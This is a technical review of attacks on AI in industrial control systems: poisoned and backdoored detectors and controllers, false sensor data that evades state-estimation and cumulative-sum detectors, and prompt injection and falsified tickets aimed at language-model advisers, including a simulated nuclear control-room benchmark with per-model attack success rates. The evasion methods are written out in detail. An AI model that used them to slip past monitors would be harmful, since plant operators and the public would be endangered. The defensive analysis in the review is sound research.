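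Kravchik and colleagues also tested three defences. They could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms on SWaT. Longer windows made poisoning harder and reduced the average F1 by only 2% to 4%. Running two detectors with different window lengths raised the number of poisoned samples needed for one artificial attack from 8 or 5 to 62, which slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

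### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response that a model learns from poisoned training data. The model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input.

Walita and colleagues planted backdoors in autoencoder detectors for a water distribution network. Their triggers were combinations of pump and valve states that never occur in normal operation, which they inserted into 2% to 20% of the training records. When the trigger accompanied an attack, the detector's average recall over 14 attacks fell from 0.58 to 0.19. Unlike a gradual poisoning campaign, this method didn't require the attacker to predict what the attack would look like, but it did require falsifying all 12 actuator states that the detector received during the attack. An attacker who controlled only one PLC reduced average recall only to 0.52.

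Poisoning could harm predictive maintenance in much the same way. A maintenance model that learns healthy vibration or temperature from normal records is an anomaly detector, so the SWaT results should apply to it fairly well. If its training data treats records of a worn bearing as healthy, the model may not warn of the next worn bearing. Other models learn from labelled examples of faults, and the closest direct evidence for these comes from the power grid. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a fault-finding model on a simulated distribution network. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, a trigger could make the model classify a voltage fault as normal operation, and more poisoning strengthened the effect. Average accuracy on clean data fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. The study is small and assumes an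 attacker who can take part in the training itself.

Language models that write PLC programs can also have backdoors. *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* (2026) describes an attack that plants one by corrupting the examples used to fine-tune the model, unlike attacks that hide instructions in documents the finished model reads. In tests, a trigger in the engineer's request made the models produce malicious code in 82.92% of cases on average, and existing defences didn't help.

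### Learned controllers

The SWaT figures cover poisoned detectors, which fail to warn of a problem. They are a poor guide to how badly a poisoned controller would behave, because a controller acts directly on the physical process. Controllers therefore need separate tests.

The clearest mathematical result is in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The plant follows a linear rule:

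xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

Here x is the plant's state, u is the control input and w is random noise. The matrix A describes how the plant evolves by itself, and B describes how it responds to the input. The engineers don't know A and B, so they design the controller from recorded data. Before using the data, they check how well it fits any model they consider plausible. A poor fit gives a high anomaly score.

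The attacker replaces every recorded state x with Tx, where T is a fixed matrix. The altered data fit a different plant, with TAT⁻¹ in place of A and TB in place of B. Tsuboi and colleagues prove that, for a suitable T, the anomaly score stays exactly the same for any data. The main condition is that T preserves the statistical size of the noise, as a rotation or reflection does.

In the tank, let x be the water level relative to the setpoint and let T be −1, which reverses the sign of x in the records. The altered records are internally consistent, but they show the level falling whenever the pump speeds up. A controller designed from them will therefore pump harder when the tank is too full.

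In a simulation of a suspension system, the attack raised the controlled system's spectral radius from 0.924 to 2.674. The spectral radius measures how disturbances grow or shrink from one step to the next, and a system is unstable when it exceeds 1. The anomaly score stayed near zero. An earlier attack method raised the spectral radius to only 1.234 and produced a huge anomaly score. However, the new attack needed large changes to the data, and the system remained stable when Tsuboi and colleagues limited those changes more strictly. The proof also assumes that the engineers know nothing about B, but a water company's engineers would know that pumping water into a tank raises the level.

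Even conventional controllers are vulnerable if engineers tune them from data. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) poisoned the tuning data of vehicle controllers so that the controllers worked normally except that they strongly amplified disturbances at one frequency. In tests with small robots, the following vehicle crashed in every run in which the vehicle ahead varied its speed by at least 0.5 m/s at that frequency, but it never crashed with a clean controller. One of the two types they attacked, the PID controller, is also the standard controller in industrial plants. Burbano and colleagues expect the method to work there, but they note that in a closed plant the attacker would have to deliver the triggering disturbance through sensor readings.

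The most direct industrial evidence comes from two commercial robot arms. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, poisoned five training demonstrations, a tenth of the set. The arms still completed 8 to 10 of 10 ordinary runs. When a common workshop object appeared at a certain place in the camera's view, the arms made the attacker's chosen mistake, such as dropping a part, in 8 to 10 of 10 runs. The movement stayed within the arm's physical limits, so a check on speed or force would not have caught it. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, examine a similar threat to a wheeled robot. None of these experiments involved a continuous process such as water treatment or refining, where slower dynamics and separate protection could change the outcome.

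### Protecting the training data

Burbano and colleagues urge developers to audit their data sources and policymakers to encourage stronger checks on provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed it. Digital signatures can support these checks. If a device signs each reading when it records it, a later edit in the historian invalidates the signature. But if an attacker falsifies the sensor, the device signs the false value. Signing also doesn't protect against wrong labels. The attack records that did so much damage in random injection were unaltered SWaT readings, so every one could have carried a valid signature.

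A company can also keep a protected set of clean data for setting thresholds and testing new models. Poisoning still degraded the neighbour-based detectors, even though their thresholds were always set on clean data. The clean set is more useful for testing, which would easily reveal a fall in F1 from 0.85 to 0.34. However, measuring F1 requires recorded attacks, and most plants have few. A plant with only normal records can count false alarms but not missed attacks.

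Backdoors are harder to find through ordinary test runs, since the poisoned robot arms passed most of them. Testers can also miss the damage if they measure only accuracy. The backdoored water-network detectors lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on the original test data, but the recall of the actuator-triggered versions fell from 0.597 to between 0.46 and 0.48.

Choosing a more robust detector reduces sensitivity somewhat. PCA and the SVM were robust to poisoned training data on SWaT, but they missed about 30% of attack records even after clean training. They also may not be robust against a cleverer attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research outside industrial control in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors in particular.

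Burbano and colleagues tried to defend controllers with regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large parameter values. It weakened the backdoors in PID controllers but made no difference to one of the two more complex controllers. They also developed a design method for the more complex type that guarantees a limit on how strongly the controller can amplify any disturbance, provided that the attacker's changes to the data stay below a chosen size.

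Retraining on clean data may not remove a backdoor. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned robot policy on clean demonstrations, it still failed its task in all five runs with the trigger present. Removing suspicious background objects from the camera image let the policy complete the task in all five runs, with little loss of speed. This filter assumes the trigger is in the background, so an attacker might evade it by putting the trigger on the part the robot handles.

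Approval before retraining fits the way plants already manage software changes. An engineer reviews the new data, compares the new model with the old one and keeps the old one ready in case of trouble. The comparison should include the original model as well as the latest one, because a gradual attack may change the model only slightly at each retraining. Normal drift also adds up over the years, so if the tank detector's lower limit has moved from 2.5 m to 1.5 m, the engineer needs evidence from outside the historian, such as hand measurements of the level, to know whether the tank really runs that low.

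## False sensor readings while the system runs

In false data injection, an attacker alters the readings that a running system receives, so that its estimate of the plant's state is wrong. The attacker doesn't have to wait for the next retraining, and the controller may be working perfectly. If a tank's true level is 3.0 m but the reading is 2.5 m, a good controller speeds up the pump, as it should for a low tank. Anyone who checks the command against the same reading will find it reasonable.

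False readings can also conceal damage that an attacker causes by other means. While Stuxnet sabotaged uranium centrifuges, it replayed normal readings to the monitoring system. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, note that this spoofing let Stuxnet avoid detection. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, take Stuxnet as evidence that some attackers have the motive and the resources to attack control systems effectively. Stuxnet's false readings only hid the damage, but a falsely low reading in the tank would also cause it, because the controller and the operator rely on the same sensor.

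### False readings that agree with each other

Power grid control centres have always received some faulty readings, which they detect using state estimation. A grid has more meters than unknown quantities, so software can calculate the state that best fits all the readings and then check how well it fits. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker can falsify readings without making the fit worse.

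They studied a linear model of the grid:

z = Hx + e

Here x lists the n unknown quantities, z lists the m meter readings and e lists the meters' random errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, and engineers derive it from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. If W is a matrix that gives more weight to more accurate meters, the best estimate of x is:

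x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the received readings and those the estimate implies. The software reports bad data if the size of the residual exceeds a threshold.

Now suppose the attacker picks any error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is:

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

The new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by c, but the residual is unchanged. The false readings match what the meters would have shown if the grid had really changed by c, so a stricter threshold cannot detect them.

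In a small example, two power lines feed one substation. Meters 1 and 2 measure the power on lines 1 and 2 in megawatts, and meter 3 measures the total. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The meters are equally accurate, and the software raises an alarm if the size of the residual exceeds 3.

| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimated power on lines 1 and 2 | Residual | Size of residual |
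|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 50 | 30 | 83 | 51 and 31 | −1, −1, 1 | 1.7 |
| Meter 1 raised by 20 | 70 | 30 | 83 | 64.3 and 24.3 | 5.7, 5.7, −5.7 | 9.8 |
| Meters 1 and 3 raised by 20 | 70 | 30 | 103 | 71 and 31 | −1, −1, 1 | 1.7 |

Raising meter 1 alone contradicts the total and sets off the alarm. Raising meters 1 and 3 together corresponds to c = (20, 0), and the software accepts that line 1 carries 71 megawatts instead of 51. A controller that uses this estimate, whether learned or conventional, might then divert power from a line with plenty of spare capacity.

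Liu and colleagues also proved that controlling any m − n + 1 meters is enough for such an attack. That is two of the three meters in the example, and 824 of the 1,122 meters in their largest test grid, which has 299 unknowns. An attacker who can choose which meters to control needs far fewer. In all five test grids, which had between 9 and 300 nodes, four meters were enough to introduce some undetectable error, because each unknown affects only a few nearby meters. In the largest grid, an attacker needed at most 27 meters to put a chosen error into any single unknown.

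The attacker must also know H, which power companies usually keep secret, and the linear model only approximates a real alternating-current grid. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) investigates whether an attacker without H can instead use a learned approximation of how power flows. Its attacker can alter only some sensors, so the false values must agree with the genuine readings the estimator still receives. Research on defences, such as *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (2026), still starts from the condition Liu and colleagues derived.

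### A slow drift in the tank

The check in the grid example uses the readings from each moment separately. An operator can also check whether readings change over time as physics requires. Suppose the water company installs flow meters on the tank's inlet and outlet. Every minute, a detector compares the change in the reported level with the change expected from the flows, which is (inflow − outflow) / 20 m².

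One common detector keeps a cumulative sum of these disagreements. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) defines it as follows:

S₀ = 0, and Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + rₖ − δ)

Here rₖ is the size of the disagreement at step k, and δ is an allowance for ordinary error. Without the allowance, S would keep growing even in normal operation. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, then resets S to zero. The water company sets δ at 0.001 m a minute and the threshold at 0.05 m.

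This works well against an attacker who changes the reading quickly. If the gap between the true level and a lower false reading grows by 0.006 m a minute, S grows by 0.005 m a minute and reaches the threshold after 10 minutes, when the reading is only 0.06 m too low.

A patient attacker lowers the reading by 0.001 m a minute, or 0.06 m an hour. The disagreement then equals the allowance, so S stays at zero and the detector never raises an alarm, whatever its threshold. Meanwhile the AI controller holds the reported level at 3.0 m, so after t hours:

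true level = 3.0 m + 0.06t m

The water reaches the high-level switch at 3.8 m after 13 hours and 20 minutes, and the switch stops the pump. If the switch failed, the tank would overflow after 16 hours and 40 minutes. Throughout, the operator's screen would show a steady 3.0 m.

The company can't simply remove the allowance, because the attack adds only 1.2 cubic metres of water an hour. If 60 cubic metres an hour normally pass through the tank, a 2% error in one flow meter would produce the same disagreement. Halving the allowance would only double the time the water takes to reach the switch. The calculation also leaves out random noise, which would sometimes push S above zero, so a careful attacker would make the false reading drift a little more slowly.

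The switch works because it has its own sensing element, which the attacker's false readings don't affect. A second level sensor would have the same advantage if the attacker couldn't reach it. If an alarm sounded whenever the two sensors differed by 0.1 m, it would sound after 1 hour and 40 minutes, with the water at only 3.1 m. A slower drift would delay the alarm, but the water would still be at 3.1 m when it sounded. The flow check doesn't limit the difference between the false level and the true one, only how fast it grows. The second sensor would also protect against a reading that drifted above the true level, for which the tank has no switch. If that drift were 0.06 m an hour, the controller would empty the tank in 50 hours.

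### How physics limits what an attacker can fake

Most plants have many more sensors than the tank, so an attacker who falsifies some of the readings has to keep them consistent with many genuine ones.

Erba and colleagues measured how much this helps defenders by attacking an autoencoder detector on two water distribution systems, a simulation with 43 signals and a physical testbed in Singapore with 82. The attacker was already disrupting the process and tried to hide this by altering the readings sent to the detector. They measured the attacker's success by how far the detector's recall fell.

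A replay like Stuxnet's was very effective when the attacker controlled every signal. Replacing all the readings with a recording from an earlier day reduced recall from 0.60 to 0 in the simulation and from 0.68 to 0.07 on the testbed. When the attacker controlled only some of the signals, replay could cause more alarms than no concealment, because old readings from one part of the system contradicted live readings from the rest. In one set of simulated attacks, replay caused more alarms until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 signals. But replaying just the signals from one PLC reduced recall in the simulation to 0.36.

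Attackers who took the relationships between signals into account needed less control. One attacker, who knew the detector completely, searched for altered values that it would classify as normal and reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing 4 of the testbed's 82 signals. Another knew only the general type of detector and trained a neural network on recorded normal data to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones. With control of one PLC's signals, this attacker reduced recall on the testbed to 0.36, or to 0.45 without being able to read the plant's other signals. When the attacker could alter all the signals, 16 hours of normal operating data was enough to train a network that reduced recall to 0.24. An intruder with read access to a historian could easily obtain that much data.

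Erba and colleagues also tried the attacks live on the testbed. The detector caught four of five disruptions when the attacker did not try to hide them, and none when the attacker did. The neural network produced each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, while the system sampled its sensors every 10 seconds. However, the attacker in the live test could alter every signal.

These false readings went to the detector, not to the PLCs. Deceiving a controller at the same time is harder because the controller's reaction changes the process, and therefore all the genuine readings. This was one obstacle in the earlier poisoning experiments on SWaT.

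### Small changes, different decisions

The tank attack would work equally well against a conventional controller. A learned controller may have a further weakness, because a small change in its inputs can cause a disproportionate change in its decision.

In reinforcement learning, the trained controller is called a policy, written π, and it chooses an action from what it observes. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack on its observations in this way:

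false observation = oₜ + δₜ, and action aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ)

Here oₜ is the genuine observation at time t, and δₜ is the attacker's change, which alters no single value by more than a fixed limit ε. The attacker changes only the observation, so the physical system responds to the action according to its true state.

Small changes to sensor readings can add up. Suppose a policy scores an action by adding or subtracting 100 readings. Shifting each reading by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 1, which may be enough to give another action the highest score. An attacker can find these directions from the policy's gradients, which show how its output responds to each input. An attacker without access to the policy can train a substitute. In the robotics study, the attacker trains the substitute using only recordings of safe operation, without sending the controller any test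 queries.

Other factors matter besides the size of the changes, as an experiment on a simulated power grid shows. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a learned agent that relieves overloaded lines in a grid with 14 nodes. Such an agent is meant to recommend actions to a human dispatcher, but in the simulation its actions took effect directly. The researchers falsified the agent's observations without changing the grid itself. They averaged the results over 35 runs, each covering up to four weeks of simulated time (8,064 five-minute steps).

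| Source of false readings | How it alters the readings | Changed decisions per 1,000 steps | Reward and survival time, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Sets a value to zero or rescales it, for 30 minutes on average | 6 to 34, depending on how often faults occur | Mostly over 90%, but lower at the highest fault rate |
| Gradient-based attacker | Changes values by up to 10% at every step | 1.7 | Over 90% |
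| Learned attacker | Chooses when to act; can set up to three values to zero or a very large number, or make changes of up to 10% | 53 | Under 30% |

The gradient-based attacker interfered at every step but rarely changed a decision, and when it did, the new decision was fairly similar to the original. The learned attacker chose when to interfere and did much more damage. Because it could also use zeros and huge values, this doesn't prove that well-timed changes of 10% are enough to black out a grid. A simple range check could catch many of those zeros and huge values. Under random faults, the agent achieved a similar result but took many more actions, which total reward doesn't reflect.

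In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) found that a crude attack could work as well as a sophisticated one. They simulated a real intersection in Cologne with a learned controller that sets the signals according to the queues that vehicles report by radio. The attacker could report imaginary vehicles in the two incoming lanes of one of the four approaches, but couldn't hide real ones or alter the data from the other approaches.

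Without an attack, the average wait was 5.3 seconds. Ten imaginary vehicles per lane raised it to 15.4 seconds, and 20 raised it to 27.2 seconds. The controller gave the attacker's approach more green time and the other approaches less. With ten imaginary vehicles per lane, the wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds.

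The attacker in these runs had trained an imitation of the controller but did not need it, because always reporting the longest permitted queue produced average waits of 17.5 and 28.4 seconds. In a separate comparison with ten imaginary vehicles per lane, an attacker with full access to the controller raised the wait to 17.0 seconds, only slightly more than the 16.4 seconds achieved with the imitation alone. When the attacker with full access could alter any observation in either direction, the wait rose to 56.4 seconds. The physical limits on false reports therefore reduced the damage far more than keeping the model secret did.

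The traffic attacker needed no skill. A longer queue earns more green time, so it was obvious which way to falsify the reading. In the grid, it is much harder to see which reading matters and when. The tank is like the intersection because a falsely low level always leads to more pumping, so keeping the AI controller's design secret would hardly protect it.

The traffic results come from one intersection, and the controller the researchers studied in detail was among the more vulnerable ones. Across five separately trained controllers, ten imaginary vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds.

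### Training controllers against an opponent

Adversarial training exposes a controller to attacks so that it can learn to cope with them. Early research on power grids used an opponent that disconnected lines but did not falsify readings. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) described an opponent for a grid-control competition. The opponent disconnected one line a day for four hours. On a scale from −100 to 100, three leading agents from that competition scored between 45 and 61 against it. A leading agent from a competition without an opponent scored 19 against it, compared with 58 when there were no attacks. With only one such agent to compare, the training may not explain the whole difference.

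Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained an attacker to find the most damaging power lines to cut, then trained a competition-winning agent against it. This raised the agent's average survival under that kind of attack from 46 to 333 steps out of 864. With no attack, the agent survived all 864 steps, up from 738. The benefit depended heavily on which attacks the agent had practised against. After training against an opponent that cut lines at random, it survived the learned attacker for only 24 steps.

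*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that adversarial training needs substantial computing power and that more sophisticated attacks may still succeed. Adversarial training also doesn't suit every model. Erba and colleagues point out that their detectors learn only from normal operation, so the defender has no attack examples to train them on.

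False readings limit a controller more fundamentally than a disconnected line, which it can usually detect. If false readings exactly match those of a different, genuine state, the controller cannot distinguish the two states and has to respond to both in the same way. Training may make a controller less sensitive to small or inconsistent changes, but it can't replace missing information about the tank's true level.

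### Protecting the measurements

An extra sensor helps against an attacker only if the attacker can't falsify it along with the original. Two identical level sensors connected to the same PLC protect against a broken sensor, but an intruder who controls the PLC's messages can alter both readings. A sensor that works on a different principle and sends its readings by a separate route gives much better protection. To rule out undetectable attacks on state estimation, a grid operator has to protect n measurements that together determine the n unknowns. Any undetectable attack would have to leave those measurements unchanged, which is possible only if c is zero. In the three-meter example, any two meters would do. Protecting the largest grid that Liu and colleagues tested would be expensive, but it would require securing only 299 meters, about a quarter of the total.

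Mass balances and other physics checks are cheaper because they often use sensors the plant already has, but their thresholds are a weakness. In *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, Gualandi and Papadopoulos note that threshold-based checks can cause false alarms and still leave some attacks undetectable. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues consider attackers who inject just enough false data at each step to reach their goal without an alarm. Against such attackers, engineers should judge a detector by how far someone could push the plant without setting it off, as well as by how many recorded attacks it catches. Without the switch, the detector on the tank would do badly on this test because the detector sets no limit on how high the water can rise.

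A plant can also test its sensors actively. In physical watermarking, the controller adds small random variations to its commands and checks that the readings respond to them, which readings from a simple replay would not do. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) warns that a watermark strong enough to be reliable may disturb control too much, especially in safety-critical systems.

Signing readings at the device protects them from later edits in the historian and can also protect them on their way to a controller. According to Erba and colleagues, full authentication of sensor signals would eventually prevent their attack at the process level, but it would also hamper normal operations. Many older field devices don't support such authentication. An attacker could also take over the machine that runs the detector and change the readings after the machine has verified them. Saleh and colleagues add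 that stolen credentials would let an attacker send false traffic reports despite cryptographic protection. They suggest checking whether reports are plausible, for instance whether a queue could grow so quickly, but they haven't tested this defence.

When two sensors disagree, staff know that something is wrong but not which reading to believe. A third independent sensor can show which reading is false if the attacker controls only one sensor. Until someone measures the tank's level by hand, the company could use the higher reading to guard against overflow and the lower one to guard against running empty. A runtime check on the AI's commands also needs a trustworthy reading, or it will allow the same harmful pumping.

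Turning off the AI doesn't necessarily help. If the PLC took over the tank's level control, it would use the same false sensor reading and also overfill the tank. At the Cologne intersection, false reports wouldn't affect signals on a fixed timetable, but the average wait would be 38.9 seconds, compared with 27.2 seconds under the learned controller when false reports added 20 vehicles to each lane.

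## Manipulated recommendations from language-model advisers

Attackers can also mislead an AI adviser through text it reads, such as a maintenance ticket. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in that text for the language model to follow.

Suppose the water company gives its operators a language-model adviser that reads maintenance tickets, alarm notes, suppliers' notices and the company's procedures, then recommends setpoints and repairs. The adviser can't send commands to the PLC, so an attacker who manipulates its recommendations also needs an operator to accept them.

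### Why a model can't keep instructions apart from data

Ordinary databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is the command and which is a value, so the database never runs the value as a command.

Language models have no enforced separation between instructions and data. According to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), a model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from all the text so far. The developer's instructions, the operator's question and a contractor's ticket all affect that prediction. Developers can mark the ticket as data and train the model to prioritise real instructions. This makes attacks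 harder, but the marks are also text, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the ticket as data.

David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged user can trick into misusing its access on their behalf. Programmers can fix this weakness in ordinary software, but may never fully fix it in a language model. David C therefore advises designers to limit the harm a deceived model can do, and to consider not using one where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

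Many proposed defences make the model ignore outside text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found that this works well in common tests, where the user's request specifies the whole task, but badly when the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way. None of the eight defences they tested combined strong security, usefulness and speed. Some of those that restricted the agent's actions tripled the computation required or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks. Control-room advice nearly always depends on current conditions, so an adviser that ignored alarm notes would be of little use.

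### Who can write what the adviser reads

*NetInjectBench* (2026) tests AI agents that help run communication networks. It hides attacks in tickets, alerts, change notes and excerpts from procedures, all of which have close counterparts in a plant. The attacks include fake approvals, fake emergencies and false claims to speak for a supplier or a security team. The table applies the same idea to the water company.

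| Text the adviser reads | Who might shape it | What a false entry could do |
|---|---|---|
| Work orders and tickets | A contractor, or someone using a contractor's account | Report a fault in a sensor that works |
| Suppliers' notices | Someone who imitates the supplier or has broken into its systems | Recommend an unsafe setting |
| Alarm notes and shift logs | An employee, or an intruder on the operators' network | Explain away a real alarm |
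| Retrieved procedures | Anyone who can edit the document store | Take the place of the correct procedure |

A plant has too many procedures and other documents for a model to read at once, so software searches for passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. An attacker can write a false passage that matches many searches. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) reports an experiment in which a single false rule made up 1.6% of the collection, yet the search returned it for about 85% of the test prompts. The model might still disregard such a rule, and more passages would compete with it in a plant's much larger library.

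Planted text can also pass from one AI agent to another. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a six-agent system in which attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time.

The attacker's text doesn't have to look like an instruction. Suppose someone files a ticket falsely reporting that the tank's level sensor reads 0.5 m too high. If the screen shows 3.0 m, an adviser that believes the ticket would reasonably recommend raising the setpoint to 3.5 m to bring the real level up to 3.0 m. Because the sensor is actually accurate, the water would rise to 3.5 m, leaving room for 6 cubic metres below the high-level switch instead of 16. If inflow then exceeded outflow by 20 cubic metres an hour, the pump would trip after 18 minutes instead of 48. A check that rejects extreme setpoints would probably accept 3.5 m.

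### False facts in industrial documents

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) measured how often such falsehoods work. Five language models produced six kinds of industrial document from source material, with tasks including reformatting product datasheets, summarising chemical hazards and writing work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. The researchers planted text either in the source document or at the end of the prompt, and the attack succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%).

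| What the planted text tries to do | Success rate, from least to most vulnerable task | Success rate against Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Falsify a fact | 74% to 97% | 45% |
| Leak information | 61% to 71% | 2% |
| Break the required format | 61% to 71% | 1% |
| Leave out required information | 27% to 78% | 5% |
| Override the original instructions | 36% to 58% | 0% |

Falsified facts were the most effective attack in every task, and they worked best on work orders, at 97%. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like an ordinary request, since people often tell a model that a figure is wrong, whereas a demand to ignore earlier instructions is suspicious in itself. The researchers recommend checking important facts against several sources.

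Attack success depended most on the choice of model. Attacks succeeded in 83.8% to 89.7% of trials against three small open-weight models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet. The Claude model is listed as 4.6 in one part of the paper and 5 in another, which matters because Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than its predecessor. The other four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the overall rate of 65.1% is a poor estimate for current systems.

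The success rate also depended on the attacker's access. Planting text in the source document, which an outside supplier could do, succeeded in 57.0% of trials. Adding the text to the prompt raised the rate to 73.2%, but in a plant that would usually require access to the software that assembles the prompt.

Each of the five models generated one source document per task from a template, and Watson and colleagues reviewed and edited the results. They counted successes by searching the output for known signs of the attack. This search might count a response as a success even if it repeated the planted text only to warn about it. Such a warning can still do harm. In one trial, Claude flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious and repeated the number in the warning.

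### A simulated nuclear control room

Planted text matters more when a model can act on it. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could persuade a team of language models to make a simulated nuclear plant unsafe.

Five AI agents run the plant. The senior reactor operator has final authority, the reactor operator and turbine operator control their parts of the plant, an auxiliary operator handles minor field work, and a safety adviser reviews decisions. In each run, the same language model plays all five roles.

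The attacker sends messages through four channels. It can pose as an outside body such as a regulator, as a manager or maintenance worker, or as a supplier, or it can speak through an auxiliary AI agent that the team consults. It can't control the plant or pose as one of the five agents. A session lasts up to ten turns, and after each turn the attacker receives a short summary of its message's effects, which it can use to plan the next message.

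The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, including control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core and containment of radioactive material. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them. The simulator calculates this from temperatures, pressures and other plant variables, so nobody has to judge whether a response sounds dangerous.

Some protections are always on, and every successful attack got past them. Fixed rules set how much authority an action needs, based on the type of action, the equipment and the condition of the plant, so an agent can't pass off a major action as routine. The rules reject some actions, such as bypassing a safety system. Other high-impact actions need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human.

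### The same attacks against four models

To compare models fairly, Lee and colleagues recorded attacks and replayed the same 149 sessions against four of them.

| Model in all five roles | Successful attacks, out of 149 | Success rate | Sessions that beat only this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |

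Fifty sessions caused at least one model to fail, and none caused all four to fail. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have largely different weaknesses, but chance could produce much the same pattern. If each model failed at its own rate, independently of the others, about 55 sessions would cause at least one model to fail, and almost certainly none would cause all four to fail. Each model was tested on each session only once, so repeated runs would be needed to separate lasting weaknesses from chance failures.

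The result suggests a defence, which is to carry out an action only when all four models approve it. None of the 149 attacks would have succeeded under this rule. Lee and colleagues treat this as a best case, because a real panel of models would be slower and more expensive, and an attacker could adapt to it. The panel might also block actions that the plant needs.

### Why fresh attacks succeeded more often

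Lee and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 72 sessions per model in each of eight combinations of conditions. The plant started either in normal operation or with a small leak of reactor coolant, ten optional guardrails were all on or all off, and the safety adviser was present or absent.

Attacks succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, much more often than in the replay. This is probably mainly because the attacking model wrote new messages for each target and could respond to what that target did. A replayed attack continues unchanged even when the new target reacts differently.

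The choice of recordings may also have lowered the replay rates. Lee and colleagues removed sessions with fewer than three attacker messages. Nearly all successful attacks caused the loss of a safety function within three turns, so they may have discarded some of the fastest successes.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate in the replay but did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against fresh attacks. The replay is better for comparing models because they all receive identical messages, while the fresh attacks are closer to what a determined attacker would do. Neither test measures the probability of an accident in a real plant.

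In the larger experiment, false authority succeeded most often, in 37.8% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Gradual escalation, in which the attacker builds trust before making the harmful request, succeeded in 29.2% and 50.3%, and urgency in 18.9% and 34.5%. Attempts to extract or exploit the agents' hidden instructions succeeded least often, in 9.0% and 10.6%.

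### Why the same guardrails helped one model more

The optional guardrails include checking message signatures, requiring two agents to agree on major actions, and making agents cite a procedure. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with and without them.

| Starting condition | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4 mini: guardrails off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5: guardrails off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Present | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
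| Normal operation | Absent | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Present | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Absent | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

The guardrails reduced the average success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 27.1% to 20.2%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the average rose from 36.4% to 38.5%, a change small enough to be chance, so there is little reason to think the guardrails made Claude less safe overall. But they clearly didn't protect it as they protected GPT-5.4 mini in normal operation with the adviser present.

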